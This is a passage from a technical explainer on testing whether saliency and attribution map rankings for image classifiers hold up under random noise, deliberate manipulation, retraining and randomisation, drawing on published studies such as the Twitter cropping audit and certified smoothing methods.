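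With 32 draws, the lead of 3 points in the earlier example is 1.7 standard errors, which falls between those two limits. If the user had predicted that the left region would lead, the lower limit would apply and the lead would pass. If the user had picked the region with the higher average, the stricter limit would apply and the lead would fail. About 43 draws would be enough to pass the stricter limit if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same.

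A related problem arises when the region comes from the map, as when a user draws a box around the brightest patch and then tests whether it is bright. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) corrects for this by calculating the p-value only over data that would have produced the same region. With perturbed copies, it is simpler to mark the regions beforehand, or to choose them using half the copies and test them on the other half.

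Adding draws until the result becomes significant also increases errors. If two regions are tied and the user tests them at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches, the chance of falsely finding a difference is about 14 per cent. Goldwasser and Hooker offer a sequential test that stays valid however often the user checks it, and a second method that discards the samples behind a failed comparison and draws new ones. The sequential test made few errors but often ran out of samples before it could verify an order of five features.

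They tested the basic procedures on five tabular datasets, such as census and credit records, with 30 inputs from each and 50 repeated runs per input. The error rate never exceeded the chosen limit, but the procedures could not verify many of the rankings. On the credit data, with a 5 per cent error limit, the procedure could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

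The theory assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed. Goldwasser and Hooker found that mild correlation did no harm, but region scores from the same altered image can be strongly correlated. For two regions, the standard deviation of the lead accounts for this correlation, as in the example. A ranking of many correlated regions needs a test designed for correlated scores, or a Bonferroni correction on the paired differences.

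### Measuring the overlap between scores

A significance test can verify a tiny lead if there are enough samples. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure instead how far apart the scores from single runs are. They run an attribution method 50 times on the same input and estimate a smooth distribution of scores for each feature. The distance between two distributions p and q is

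d(p, q) = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves) / (area under the higher of the two).

The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9. A k of 1 means that even the top two features' distributions overlap too much to meet that threshold.

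The threshold of 0.9 is strict. For two independent normal distributions with the same spread, it requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations, or a reversal rate of 3 per cent. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a reversal rate of 27 per cent. The example with a 38 per cent reversal rate would have a distance of only 0.29, and more runs would not raise it.

Overlap between two regions' score distributions can be misleading when the scores rise and fall together. Suppose the left region scores exactly 3 points higher than the right in every draw, but both scores vary by 20 points between draws. The distance between their distributions is about 0.11, which suggests that the order is unreliable, even though the order never reverses. Conti and colleagues assume that features are independent near the input. For regions in perturbed images, counting the draws in which the order reverses is simpler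 and more accurate.

Their experiments used 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets, on subjects such as diabetes and mobile phones. They compared LIME with SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by adding it to different combinations of other features, and with two other methods, one of which assigned scores at random. For one type of classifier, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's on every input in two datasets, and on 74 and 96 per cent of inputs in the other two. In the first two datasets, SHAP's scores were almost identical in every run. Using fewer than 50 runs usually gave similar distances, although five runs made the features in one dataset look more separate than they were.

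### Which kind of randomness the test covers

The three methods do not all test the effect of changing the image.

| Method | What varies between runs | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| MeTFA | Noise in the image, plus any random sampling by the attribution method | Each pixel with a threshold |
| Goldwasser and Hooker | The attribution method's own sampling | The top K features with lower-ranked ones |
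| k-stability | The attribution method's own sampling | The top features with one another |

Plain gradient maps and DeepRare use no random sampling, so fifty runs on one image would give identical maps and the highest possible k-stability. Those runs would not show what happens if the image shifts by one pixel. To test that, the user has to supply scores from perturbed copies of the image.

With a method such as LIME, results vary across draws because of both the image changes and the method's own random sampling. Running the method several times on each copy separates the two. If one region's lead over another has a standard deviation of 10 points across draws and 6 points among repeated runs on the same copy, the image changes account for √(10² − 6²), or 8 points. Using more samples within each run would reduce the 6 points but not the 8.

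### When only the highest point matters

Some programs use a saliency map to make a single choice, so a tiny difference can decide the outcome. Twitter, for example, used an attention model to crop pictures for previews. The model scored a grid of points, and the program usually centred the crop as closely as possible on the highest-scoring point.

In 2020, users complained that Twitter's image-cropping model favoured light-skinned people. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, tested this by joining photographs of two people side by side and recording which person contained the point the model scored highest. They used 10,000 random pairs for each comparison between groups. The model strongly favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people. When a white woman was paired with a Black man, the highest-scoring point was on the woman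 in 63.5 per cent of pairs.

The model's preference by race depended on the test method. When the researchers scored each photograph separately and compared the highest scores, the model favoured Black men over white men, reversing the earlier result, but it still favoured women. A person's score therefore depended partly on what else was in the picture.

Yee and colleagues observe that people in the same photograph usually get only slightly different scores. The program still crops the picture around one of them, and everyone who uploads that photograph gets the same result. They call this argmax bias, after the mathematical term for choosing the option with the highest value. They suggest choosing at random according to the model's scores, or letting the user pick among several crops, and they recommend that Twitter stop using saliency to crop pictures.

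The audit did not measure how often small image changes move the highest point to another person, but this test could identify photographs where the choice of crop is nearly arbitrary. If the point moves in 38 per cent of copies, the maps give little basis for choosing one crop over another. Averaging them would make the choice more repeatable, but the same person would still be passed over every time, and any consistent preference for one group would remain.

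### What to report

A report on a saliency ranking should include:

- how the user defined the regions and calculated their scores, and whether they chose the regions before seeing the maps
- the number of draws and the size and probability of each perturbation
- the average lead, its standard deviation between draws and its standard error
- the reversal rate as a count with an interval, such as 12 of 32 draws, or 37.5 per cent (23 to 55)
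- any significance test, the number of comparisons and whether the number of draws was fixed in advance
- for a classifier, how many copies changed the predicted class and whether the analysis includes them
- whether the runs varied the image, the attribution method's own sampling or both

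## Random changes compared with worst-case changes

A low reversal rate means that typical small changes do not reverse a ranking. It is weak evidence that the ranking would hold under a change chosen to reverse it, even one far smaller than the noise in the test. This matters when someone could gain from manipulating the ranking, such as a company that sends an auditor an image along with its attribution map.

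### Why random draws miss the worst case

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it can be changed in 150,528 independent directions. For very small changes, one region's lead in saliency over another falls fastest in one particular direction. A random change spreads over all the directions, and typically only about 1/√150,528 of its length, or 1/388, lies along that one.

If a change of a certain size in the worst direction would lower the lead by 20 points, random noise of the same total size would typically move it by 0.05 points. About one draw in 19,000 would lower the lead by at least 0.2 points, which is 1 per cent of the worst case, and practically none would lower it by a full point. Running 1,000 draws instead of 32 therefore makes no difference. The calculation assumes that the lead changes smoothly, which is only roughly true of gradient maps.

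Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, found the same square-root relationship for class labels. If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest deliberate change that alters the label, where d is the number of values in the image. For the ImageNet classifiers they tested, √d is about 400. An attacker confined to a random 1 per cent of the directions should need a change only 10 times the minimum, and on two of these networks the measured average was within 4 per cent of that prediction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports a gap of the same order for Gaussian noise.

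A classifier has few sensitive directions because it has few outputs. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026) show in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* that very small image changes affect the predicted probabilities along at most C − 1 directions, where C is the number of classes, so there is only one direction with two classes. A saliency map has thousands of scores, so it can change in many more ways than a prediction can.

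### Imperceptible changes that alter a map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that would alter its attribution map but not its predicted label. They used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. The attribution methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference image.

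Each pixel value could change by at most 8 out of 255. Moving every value up or down by 8 at random left an average overlap of less than 30 per cent between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. Deliberate changes of the same size reduced the overlap much further, while the classifier's label stayed the same and its confidence hardly changed. In one photograph of a truck, the highlighted area moved to a cloud above it.

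The random changes disturbed small patches of the maps but mostly preserved their overall shape. A test with random noise would therefore have shown that the ranking of single pixels was unstable. But a ranking of large regions might well have passed the test even if a deliberate change could still reverse it.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which the class score depends on one weighted sum of the pixel values. The gradient changes in proportion to the change in that sum. If each pixel changes in the direction of its weight's sign, all the contributions add up, whereas random changes mostly cancel. With equal weights, the ratio of the worst-case change in the sum to the random one is again √d. The model accounts for the size of the effect but not for the reordering, because every pixel's gradient changes by the same percentage and the ranking holds. Reordering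 requires a network with several units whose gradients change by different amounts.

In larger networks, the direction that changes the map most is also largely unrelated to the one that changes the prediction most, which helps explain why the label can stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the maps for the original and changed images may both be correct. Each map describes the network's sensitivity at its own image, and the network behaves differently at the two images.

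Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and altered images to produce maps they had chosen in advance. For each of six attribution methods, they took 100 images, paired each with a second image, and altered the first until its map resembled the second's. In one example, a photograph of a dog ended up with a map like that of a cat photograph. The changes were hardly visible, every classification stayed the same, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001. They used the network VGG-16 and got comparable results for gradient maps on three other networks.

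Averaging makes such manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it. When Dombrowski and colleagues aimed their changes directly at maps averaged over 10 noisy copies, the manipulated maps resembled the target less closely, and the changes to the image were at least as large as before. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, averaging raised the top-k overlap after an attack on plain gradient maps only from 0.34 to 0.39. For a network trained specifically to keep its maps stable, the overlap was 0.84 with or without averaging.

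Training a network to protect its labels is not enough to protect its saliency maps. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked the maps of two small digit classifiers, one of which had been trained this way. The overlap between the original and attacked maps was 58.5 per cent for that classifier and 57.3 per cent for the other.

All of these experiments concern attribution methods. The argument about directions also applies to attention models, but the experiments don't measure how easily someone could manipulate DeepRare's ranking of two buttons.

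### How averaging can give a guarantee

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and counts how often each result occurs. For changes up to a certain size, it can rule out a better attack, which testing against known attacks can't do. It needs no knowledge of how the network works.

If someone alters an image slightly, the noisy copies of the altered image cover nearly the same pictures as the noisy copies of the original. The guarantee depends on this overlap, because a result that is common in one set of copies then can't be rare in the other.

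To make this exact, let r be the total size of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. If a result occurs with probability p around the original, its probability around the altered image is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The result remains the majority result as long as the expression above stays greater than one half, which requires r to be less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius.

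For two regions, p is one minus the reversal rate under Gaussian noise. Suppose a user predicts that the left region will lead, adds noise with σ = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sees no reversals in 32 draws. With 95 per cent confidence, the left region leads in at least 91.1 per cent of all possible draws. Φ⁻¹(0.911) is about 1.34, and multiplying it by σ gives a radius of 0.0134. No change with a total size below this radius can make the right region lead in most noisy copies. If the true reversal rate were 38 per cent, the radius would be only 0.003.

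Levine and colleagues applied the idea to the overlap between the top K pixels of two averaged maps, with scores between 0 and 1. Take K = 1,000, and let a be the 600th-highest score in the averaged map and b the 1,400th-highest. At least 600 of the top 1,000 pixels are certain to remain there, under any change up to size r, if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − 2r/σ) ≥ b.

The 2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. In practice, the user also has to subtract a margin for the limited number of copies.

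The bound was useless for SmoothGrad. With 50 copies, the margin alone requires a gap of at least 0.79 between the two scores. Levine and colleagues raised the number of copies to 8,192, which cut the required gap to about 0.06, but the bound was still too weak. It became useful when they set each map's highest-scoring pixels to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. Most scaled gradients are probably close to zero, so the gaps between their averages are small, whereas an average of ones and zeros can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

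### Certifying each pixel

A guaranteed overlap of 60 per cent doesn't identify which pixels will stay. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, in five steps:

1. Compute an attribution map and label each pixel 1 if its score is in the top K per cent and 0 otherwise.
2. Repeat this for many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
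3. For each pixel, test whether the probability of its more common label is above a threshold τ.
4. Keep the label of every pixel that passes and abstain on the rest.
5. Report the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), within which the kept labels can't change.

With their default settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674, or 0.10.

The last three steps come from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which certifies networks that assign every pixel to a class such as road or car. A single unstable pixel can prevent the whole picture from being certified at once, so the method can abstain on individual pixels. It also corrects for the number of tests, so the error rate of 0.001 that Anani and colleagues set applies to the whole map. The chance that one or more of the kept labels lack the guarantee is therefore at most 1 in 1,000.

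This correction makes the test much stricter than the 0.75 threshold alone. A Bonferroni correction for 50,176 pixels allows each pixel an error rate of about 2 in 100 million, so with 100 copies, a pixel must keep its label in at least 96 of them. The Holm correction, which Fischer and colleagues prefer, relaxes this slightly once most pixels have passed. With fewer than 62 copies, no pixel could pass under Bonferroni even if its label never changed.

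A higher threshold gives a larger radius but needs more copies. At τ = 0.95, the radius would be 0.25, and the Bonferroni correction would require at least 346 copies, all in agreement. When Anani and colleagues tried this threshold with 100 copies, certification dropped to zero for every method.

### Which methods Anani and colleagues could certify

The researchers tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers (four convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16), using 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. They computed each method's map both at the input pixels and at the network's last spatial layer.

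At the input, most gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which passes only positive gradients back through the network). RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. On ResNet-18, deleting the pixels certified for these two methods caused the steepest initial drops in the classifier's confidence, so those pixels had more influence on its predictions.

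RISE probably leads partly because its maps are coarse. Its masks start as grids of 6 by 6 cells, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores, and each map already combines the results of 6,000 masks. Certifying one image with 100 noisy copies therefore takes about 600,000 runs of the network.

A pixel that fails certification may still keep its rank under a tiny change to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 38 steps out of 255, and a gradient map may change a great deal under noise this large while staying steady under much smaller changes.

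The share of certified pixels also depends on K. If a method assigned scores at random and K were 5, each pixel would have a 95 per cent chance of getting the label 0 in each copy. About 44 per cent of the pixels would get that label in at least 96 of 100 copies, and the procedure would certify them as unimportant. If K were 50, almost no pixels would be certified. Users should therefore look at the pixels certified as important separately from those certified as unimportant.

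Nearly all methods did better at the last layer, and plain gradients and guided backpropagation had the highest shares on the convolutional networks. To check what these maps highlighted, Anani and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured how many of the pixels certified as important fell in the correct quarter. Both methods scored about the same as random selection would. Their maps showed an almost constant grid pattern that came from the network's pooling layers, so they were stable but uninformative about the image.

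RISE was again both stable and good at localisation at the last layer, and so was occlusion, which covers one patch at a time. Grad-CAM and similar methods also did well on convolutional networks but poorly on the transformer.

### How small the certified radius is

A radius of 0.10 is small because it limits the total change to the image. If that change is spread evenly over 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, each value can change by 0.00026, or 0.07 of one step on a 255-step scale. The guarantee also covers changing about 650 of the values by one full step each.

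| Change to the image | Total size | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.10 | 1 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.7 | 17 |
| Every value changes by one step | 1.5 | 15 |
| Every value changes by 8 steps, the limit in the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues | 12 | 120 |
| Typical noise in one copy, with σ = 0.15 | 58 | 580 |

These figures assume that Anani and colleagues added the noise to pixel values between 0 and 1, which they don't state in their paper. If they added it after the usual division by about 0.22, the radius would be only about 0.02 on the original scale. Levine and colleagues state that their pixel values range from 0 to 1, and their certificates for ImageNet images use a radius of 0.03 on that scale.

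The guarantee applies only to the smoothed map, not to a single map computed from the original image. A pixel certified as important may fall outside the top K per cent of that single map, because the certificate describes what happens under noise.

The radius doesn't cover shifts or flips either, since both can change many pixels by large amounts. Moving a full-height vertical edge between black and white by one pixel is a change of total size 26. Fischer and colleagues note that certifying a rotation requires random rotations instead of pixel noise and a different theorem, and the same approach could work for shifts.

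For whole-pixel shifts and flips, however, a user can find the worst case more simply by computing a map for every version of the image and checking whether any reverses the ranking. Combining the 256 shifts from −8 to 7 pixels along both axes with the four flip combinations gives 1,024 versions.

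## Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

Suppose a program gives every pixel a score of 100, whatever the image. No shift, flip, colour change or deliberate attack can alter its map, so the map is perfectly stable. But it is useless because it doesn't show which pixels matter most to the model's output.

All the scores in that map are tied, but a map with a ranking can be just as useless. If the program gives the middle of the page a score of 255 and lowers the score steadily toward the edges, a button near the centre always outranks one farther out. Flips leave each button's distance from the centre unchanged and small shifts barely affect it, so the reversal rate is zero unless two buttons are almost equally far from the centre.

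An edge detector is a more realistic example. It scores each pixel by how sharply the brightness changes there. When the image shifts by whole pixels or flips, the scores move with it exactly. Brightening the image by 2 per cent raises every score by 2 per cent, so without clipping their order stays the same. An edge detector would pass these tests more easily than most attribution methods, even though it doesn't use the classifier.

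*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* gives a real example of a saliency map approaching a constant map, which is useless. Its attribution method weights pixels by their squared gradients, and a temperature setting controls how evenly it spreads the weights. At a very high temperature, every pixel gets the same score. The paper's measure of noise in the map kept improving as the temperature rose, but the maps did best on faithfulness tests, and overlapped best with the object, at a moderate temperature.

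Even at the recommended temperature, the gain in stability brought almost no gain in faithfulness. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports that on ImageNet the method was on average about 55 times as stable as the next-best one, but its average lead was only 0.44 per cent on three tests of faithfulness that remove or restore pixels in order of score.

The paper's appendix compares the noise measure with other measures across six methods and six networks. The noise measure's rank correlation was 0.91 to 0.93 with two measures of stability, but only 0.52 to 0.55 with a third and at most 0.66 with measures of how concentrated the scores are.

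Part of the close agreement among the measures may come from the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 makes a map 1,000 times as stable on the first two stability measures and improves the noise measure, but the ranking stays the same. Rescaling doesn't affect the third stability measure, because it divides by the size of the map's scores. Agreement among several stability measures is therefore weak evidence that a map is good.

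### Does the map depend on the classifier?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that several attribution methods produced maps strikingly similar to an edge detector's output. They designed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

The first test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers. For Inception v3, a photo classifier, the researchers did this in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and computed a new map after each stage. If the map stays the same after all the learned weights are replaced, it can't explain what the network learned.

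In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps match, they don't depend on the real relationship between images and labels.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed in the first test, even when every weight was random. They changed in the second test but still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

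The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomising the network's layers, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. The outline stays visible because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and the same pixel in a reference image. If the reference is black, the black background of a handwritten digit scores zero with any network.

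Adebayo and colleagues also show why an untrained network's saliency map can show edges. In a network with one layer of three-by-three filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a flat area the units are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge some units are active and others aren't, so the gradient differs and the edge appears in the map.

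Passing both randomisation tests is only a minimum requirement. A program could use the network's weights to pick an arbitrary colour and score each pixel by how close it is to that colour. New weights would give a completely different map, so the program would pass both tests. Its scores would also move with the image and barely change under slight colour jitter, but they would contain no information about how the network classifies anything.

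*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first test to a transformer and finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, which it takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because the arbitrary-colour map would also pass the test.

### Maps that depend on how the image is stored

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) looked for the opposite fault, a map that changes when the classifier's behaviour doesn't. They trained a digit classifier on pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancels the subtraction. They call this change in pixel values a constant shift, although nothing in the picture moves.

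A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where x is the image, w the weights and b a constant. If a fixed shift m is added to every image, changing the constant to b − w·m leaves the result unchanged. The adjusted network therefore has the same outputs and gradients on the shifted images as the original network has on the unshifted ones.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value breaks this match:

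| | Gradient | Value, 0 to 1 | Score | Value, −1 to 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pixel B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel A ranks first when the image is stored with zero as black, and pixel B ranks first when the same image is stored with zero as white. The ranking changes because the scores measure importance relative to a pixel value of zero.

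Averaging doesn't solve this problem. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad is sensitive to the constant shift whenever the method it averages is. With slight noise, pixel A would lead in almost every draw under the first encoding and trail in almost every draw under the second. Both reversal rates would be close to zero, yet the two rankings would be opposite. Users of such a method should report the reference value and repeat the ranking with another one.

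### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether high-scoring pixels carry useful information. In every training and test image, they replaced the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks on the altered images and measured how accurate the networks were. If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster when the highest-scoring pixels are removed than when random pixels are.

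New networks were trained because unfamiliar images confuse an existing one. When 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were removed at random, the original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the original network's failure came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

The benchmark covered 18 methods and three datasets, with five networks for each setting, or about 1,350 in all. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad, which averaged the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, did worse than a single map and took more computing time. Two variants did far better than both random rankings and the methods they were built on: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses the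 variance of the gradients across the noisy copies.

The three are closely related, because the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Here are two pixels with gradients from two noisy copies:

| Gradients | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 and −4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

SmoothGrad ranks the steady pixel first, while both variants rank the changeable one first. The benchmark may mean that pixels with changeable gradients often carry useful information, which plain averaging cancels. The variants may also have done better because they ignore signs. SmoothGrad keeps the signs in the paper's formulas, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient ranks last even if it is very important.

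*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that retraining can also mislead, because the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map selects exactly the pixels of a boat, removing them leaves a boat-shaped patch in the photograph. The new network could learn to recognise that shape, so accuracy would stay high and a good map would score badly.

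Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that the new network isn't the one that produced the maps, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a repeated clue is gone. The benchmark averages over a whole dataset, so it can't confirm the ranking of two regions in one image.

Later research found that filling removed areas with a fixed value can distort the results. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans without retraining. Three fill the patch with a fixed value, and the fourth, an attention mask, excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations. The table gives the classifier's average confidence as patches are removed in order of score, so lower is better.

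| Ranking method | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods score about the same as a random ranking, so the test barely separates good maps from bad ones. Grad-CAM scores much better than random with the attention mask.

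Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings of methods depend strongly on how the patches are removed, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients, take the top two places however the patches are removed, and the gaps between them are well within the margins of error. The study also covers only one network, which classified 57 per cent of its 116 test scans correctly. Still, anyone who relies on a deletion test should run it with at least two kinds of replacement and include a random ranking.

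### What averaging costs

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, describe a trade-off between stability and fidelity. Stability in their sense means that the map stays similar when the network learns from different training data. Fidelity means that the averaged map stays close to the single map without added noise. They prove that the possible loss of fidelity is at most

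Λσ√m,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, m is the number of values in the image and Λ depends on the network's weights. Doubling the noise doubles this limit. Their limit on instability falls as the noise increases.

Extremely strong noise leaves almost nothing of the original image in the noisy copies. The smoothed class score then barely depends on that image, so its gradients approach zero for every network, and the maps all agree because they are nearly constant.

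"Fidelity" here means closeness to the original map, not faithfulness to the model's reasons. If the original map mostly reflects the facet of the score surface that the image happens to fall on, a map that differs from it may be better. Ye and Farnia suggest favouring fidelity when investigating a particular misclassification and stability when using a classifier to study a natural phenomenon.

To test the effect, they trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the networks' maps for the same test images. They also compared pairs of ready-made networks that differed in other ways. Each averaged map used 100 copies of the image with noise of 15 per cent of the pixel range. For each pair of maps, they divided the number of pixels in both top 500s by the number in at least one.

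| Difference between the networks | Single gradient maps | Averaged maps |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training recipe | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T) | 0.025 | 0.068 |

Averaging roughly doubled the agreement, but it remained low. A score of 0.122 means the two maps share about 109 of their top 500 pixels. Each network's ranking could be steady under small image changes even though almost four-fifths of the top pixels differ between the two networks.

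Grad-CAM maps from the two separately trained networks looked much more alike, with an SSIM of 0.872, but their top-500 score was only 0.110. Two broad highlighted areas can look almost the same but peak in different places.

### Differences between training runs

Networks trained on the same images can produce different saliency maps, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 networks of each type and computed a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the overall size of the average map divided by the overall size of the variation between networks. A ratio below 1 means the variation is larger than what the maps have in common.

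On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the results were:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients didn't raise the ratio for any of the three networks. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, it raised the ratio slightly, but the ratio stayed below 1. The small differences between these two rows mean little because the researchers used a different number of images for each. The overall result makes sense because all the noisy copies of an image pass through the same network, so averaging them can't remove a bias that the network acquired by chance during training.

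Averaging maps from separately trained networks reduces this variation. With 30 networks, the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, which would take ResNet18 with SmoothGrad from 0.681 to about 3.7. This requires 30 training runs, and the averaged map describes what such networks typically use rather than what a particular one uses.

Woerl and colleagues stress that variation between networks doesn't make the maps wrong. Some of the variation seems to arise because the networks rely on different features of the same object. An auditor examining one network in use can ignore the other 29, but a doctor who wants to know which features of a tissue sample predict disease has to check that the ranking holds across networks.

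### When an unstable map is correct

A classifier can switch which evidence it uses, and a faithful map should then switch too. Suppose a network has one detector for wheels and one for headlights, and its "car" score is the higher of their two outputs. In the original photograph, the wheel detector outputs 5.1 and the headlight detector 5.0. Slightly strengthening the wheels raises the car score, but slightly strengthening the headlights does not, so a gradient map correctly highlights the wheels.

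A barely visible change to the image might lower the wheel detector's output to 4.9. The gradient map would then highlight the headlights, which is also correct, although the car score would fall only from 5.1 to 5.0. If half of the random changes have this effect, the region ranking reverses in half of the copies. The average map would highlight both regions, although no single copy's map does.

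A deletion test could mislead the user here. Covering the wheels in the original photograph lowers the score by only 0.1, because the network can still use the headlights. Covering both regions would show that the network needs at least one of them. A user who finds a high reversal rate should therefore cover the two regions separately and together before concluding that the attribution method is at fault.

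Bhusal and colleagues studied adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to cause mistakes. The training made maps steadier when the researchers added noise to the image, but worsened Agarwal and colleagues' ratio of map change to output change. For plain gradients, the ratio rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on small pictures of clothing and from 2.74 to 2.88 on the ten-class ImageNet subset.

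The ratio of the change in the map to the change in the output can rise because the output changes less. If training reduces the change in the map from 10 to 6 and the change in the output from 5 to 2, the ratio rises from 2 to 3, although the map has become steadier. The researchers interpret the higher ratio as maps changing even though the output hardly does, but adversarial training is meant to steady the output, so the smaller change in the output may explain part of the result.

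Adding a blur step inside the network lowered the ratios to 11.77 and 2.77, still slightly worse than with ordinary training. The classifiers that produced steadier maps were also much less accurate. Accuracy on the ImageNet subset was 96.3 per cent with ordinary training, 70.8 per cent with adversarial training, and 66.6 per cent with adversarial training and the blur together.

In a survey of 65 graduate students, 58 per cent found the maps from the blurred networks the easiest to understand. They rated how well these maps explained the decision at 3.33 out of 5, compared with 2.08 for maps from ordinarily trained networks. The students could judge whether a map looked sensible but not whether it was faithful, so they might also have rated an edge map highly.

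### Checking an attention model against human gaze

The edge map is useless for attribution because it ignores the classifier. But an attention model should be judged by whether viewers look where it predicts, so an edge map can be a good one if people look at sharp edges. A map that favours the middle of the page can also be good if people tend to look there.

A ranking can hold across every draw and still be wrong. Suppose the correct scores for two buttons are 100 on the left and 105 on the right, but the model scores the left button 10 points too high because of its position. The left button then leads by about 5 points in every draw. If that lead varies by only a point or so, neither 32 draws nor 10,000 will contain a reversal. Adding horizontal flips would expose this bias, but not a bias toward large, high-contrast shapes, because flipping doesn't change size or contrast.

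Eye tracking can expose such a bias if viewers see the same kind of image. For cookie banners, researchers could run the gaze study that Grossman and colleagues suggest and count how often the model picks the same button as most viewers. If it did so on 65 of 100 banners, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 55 to 74 per cent. That agreement would be better than guessing but too weak for judging a single banner.

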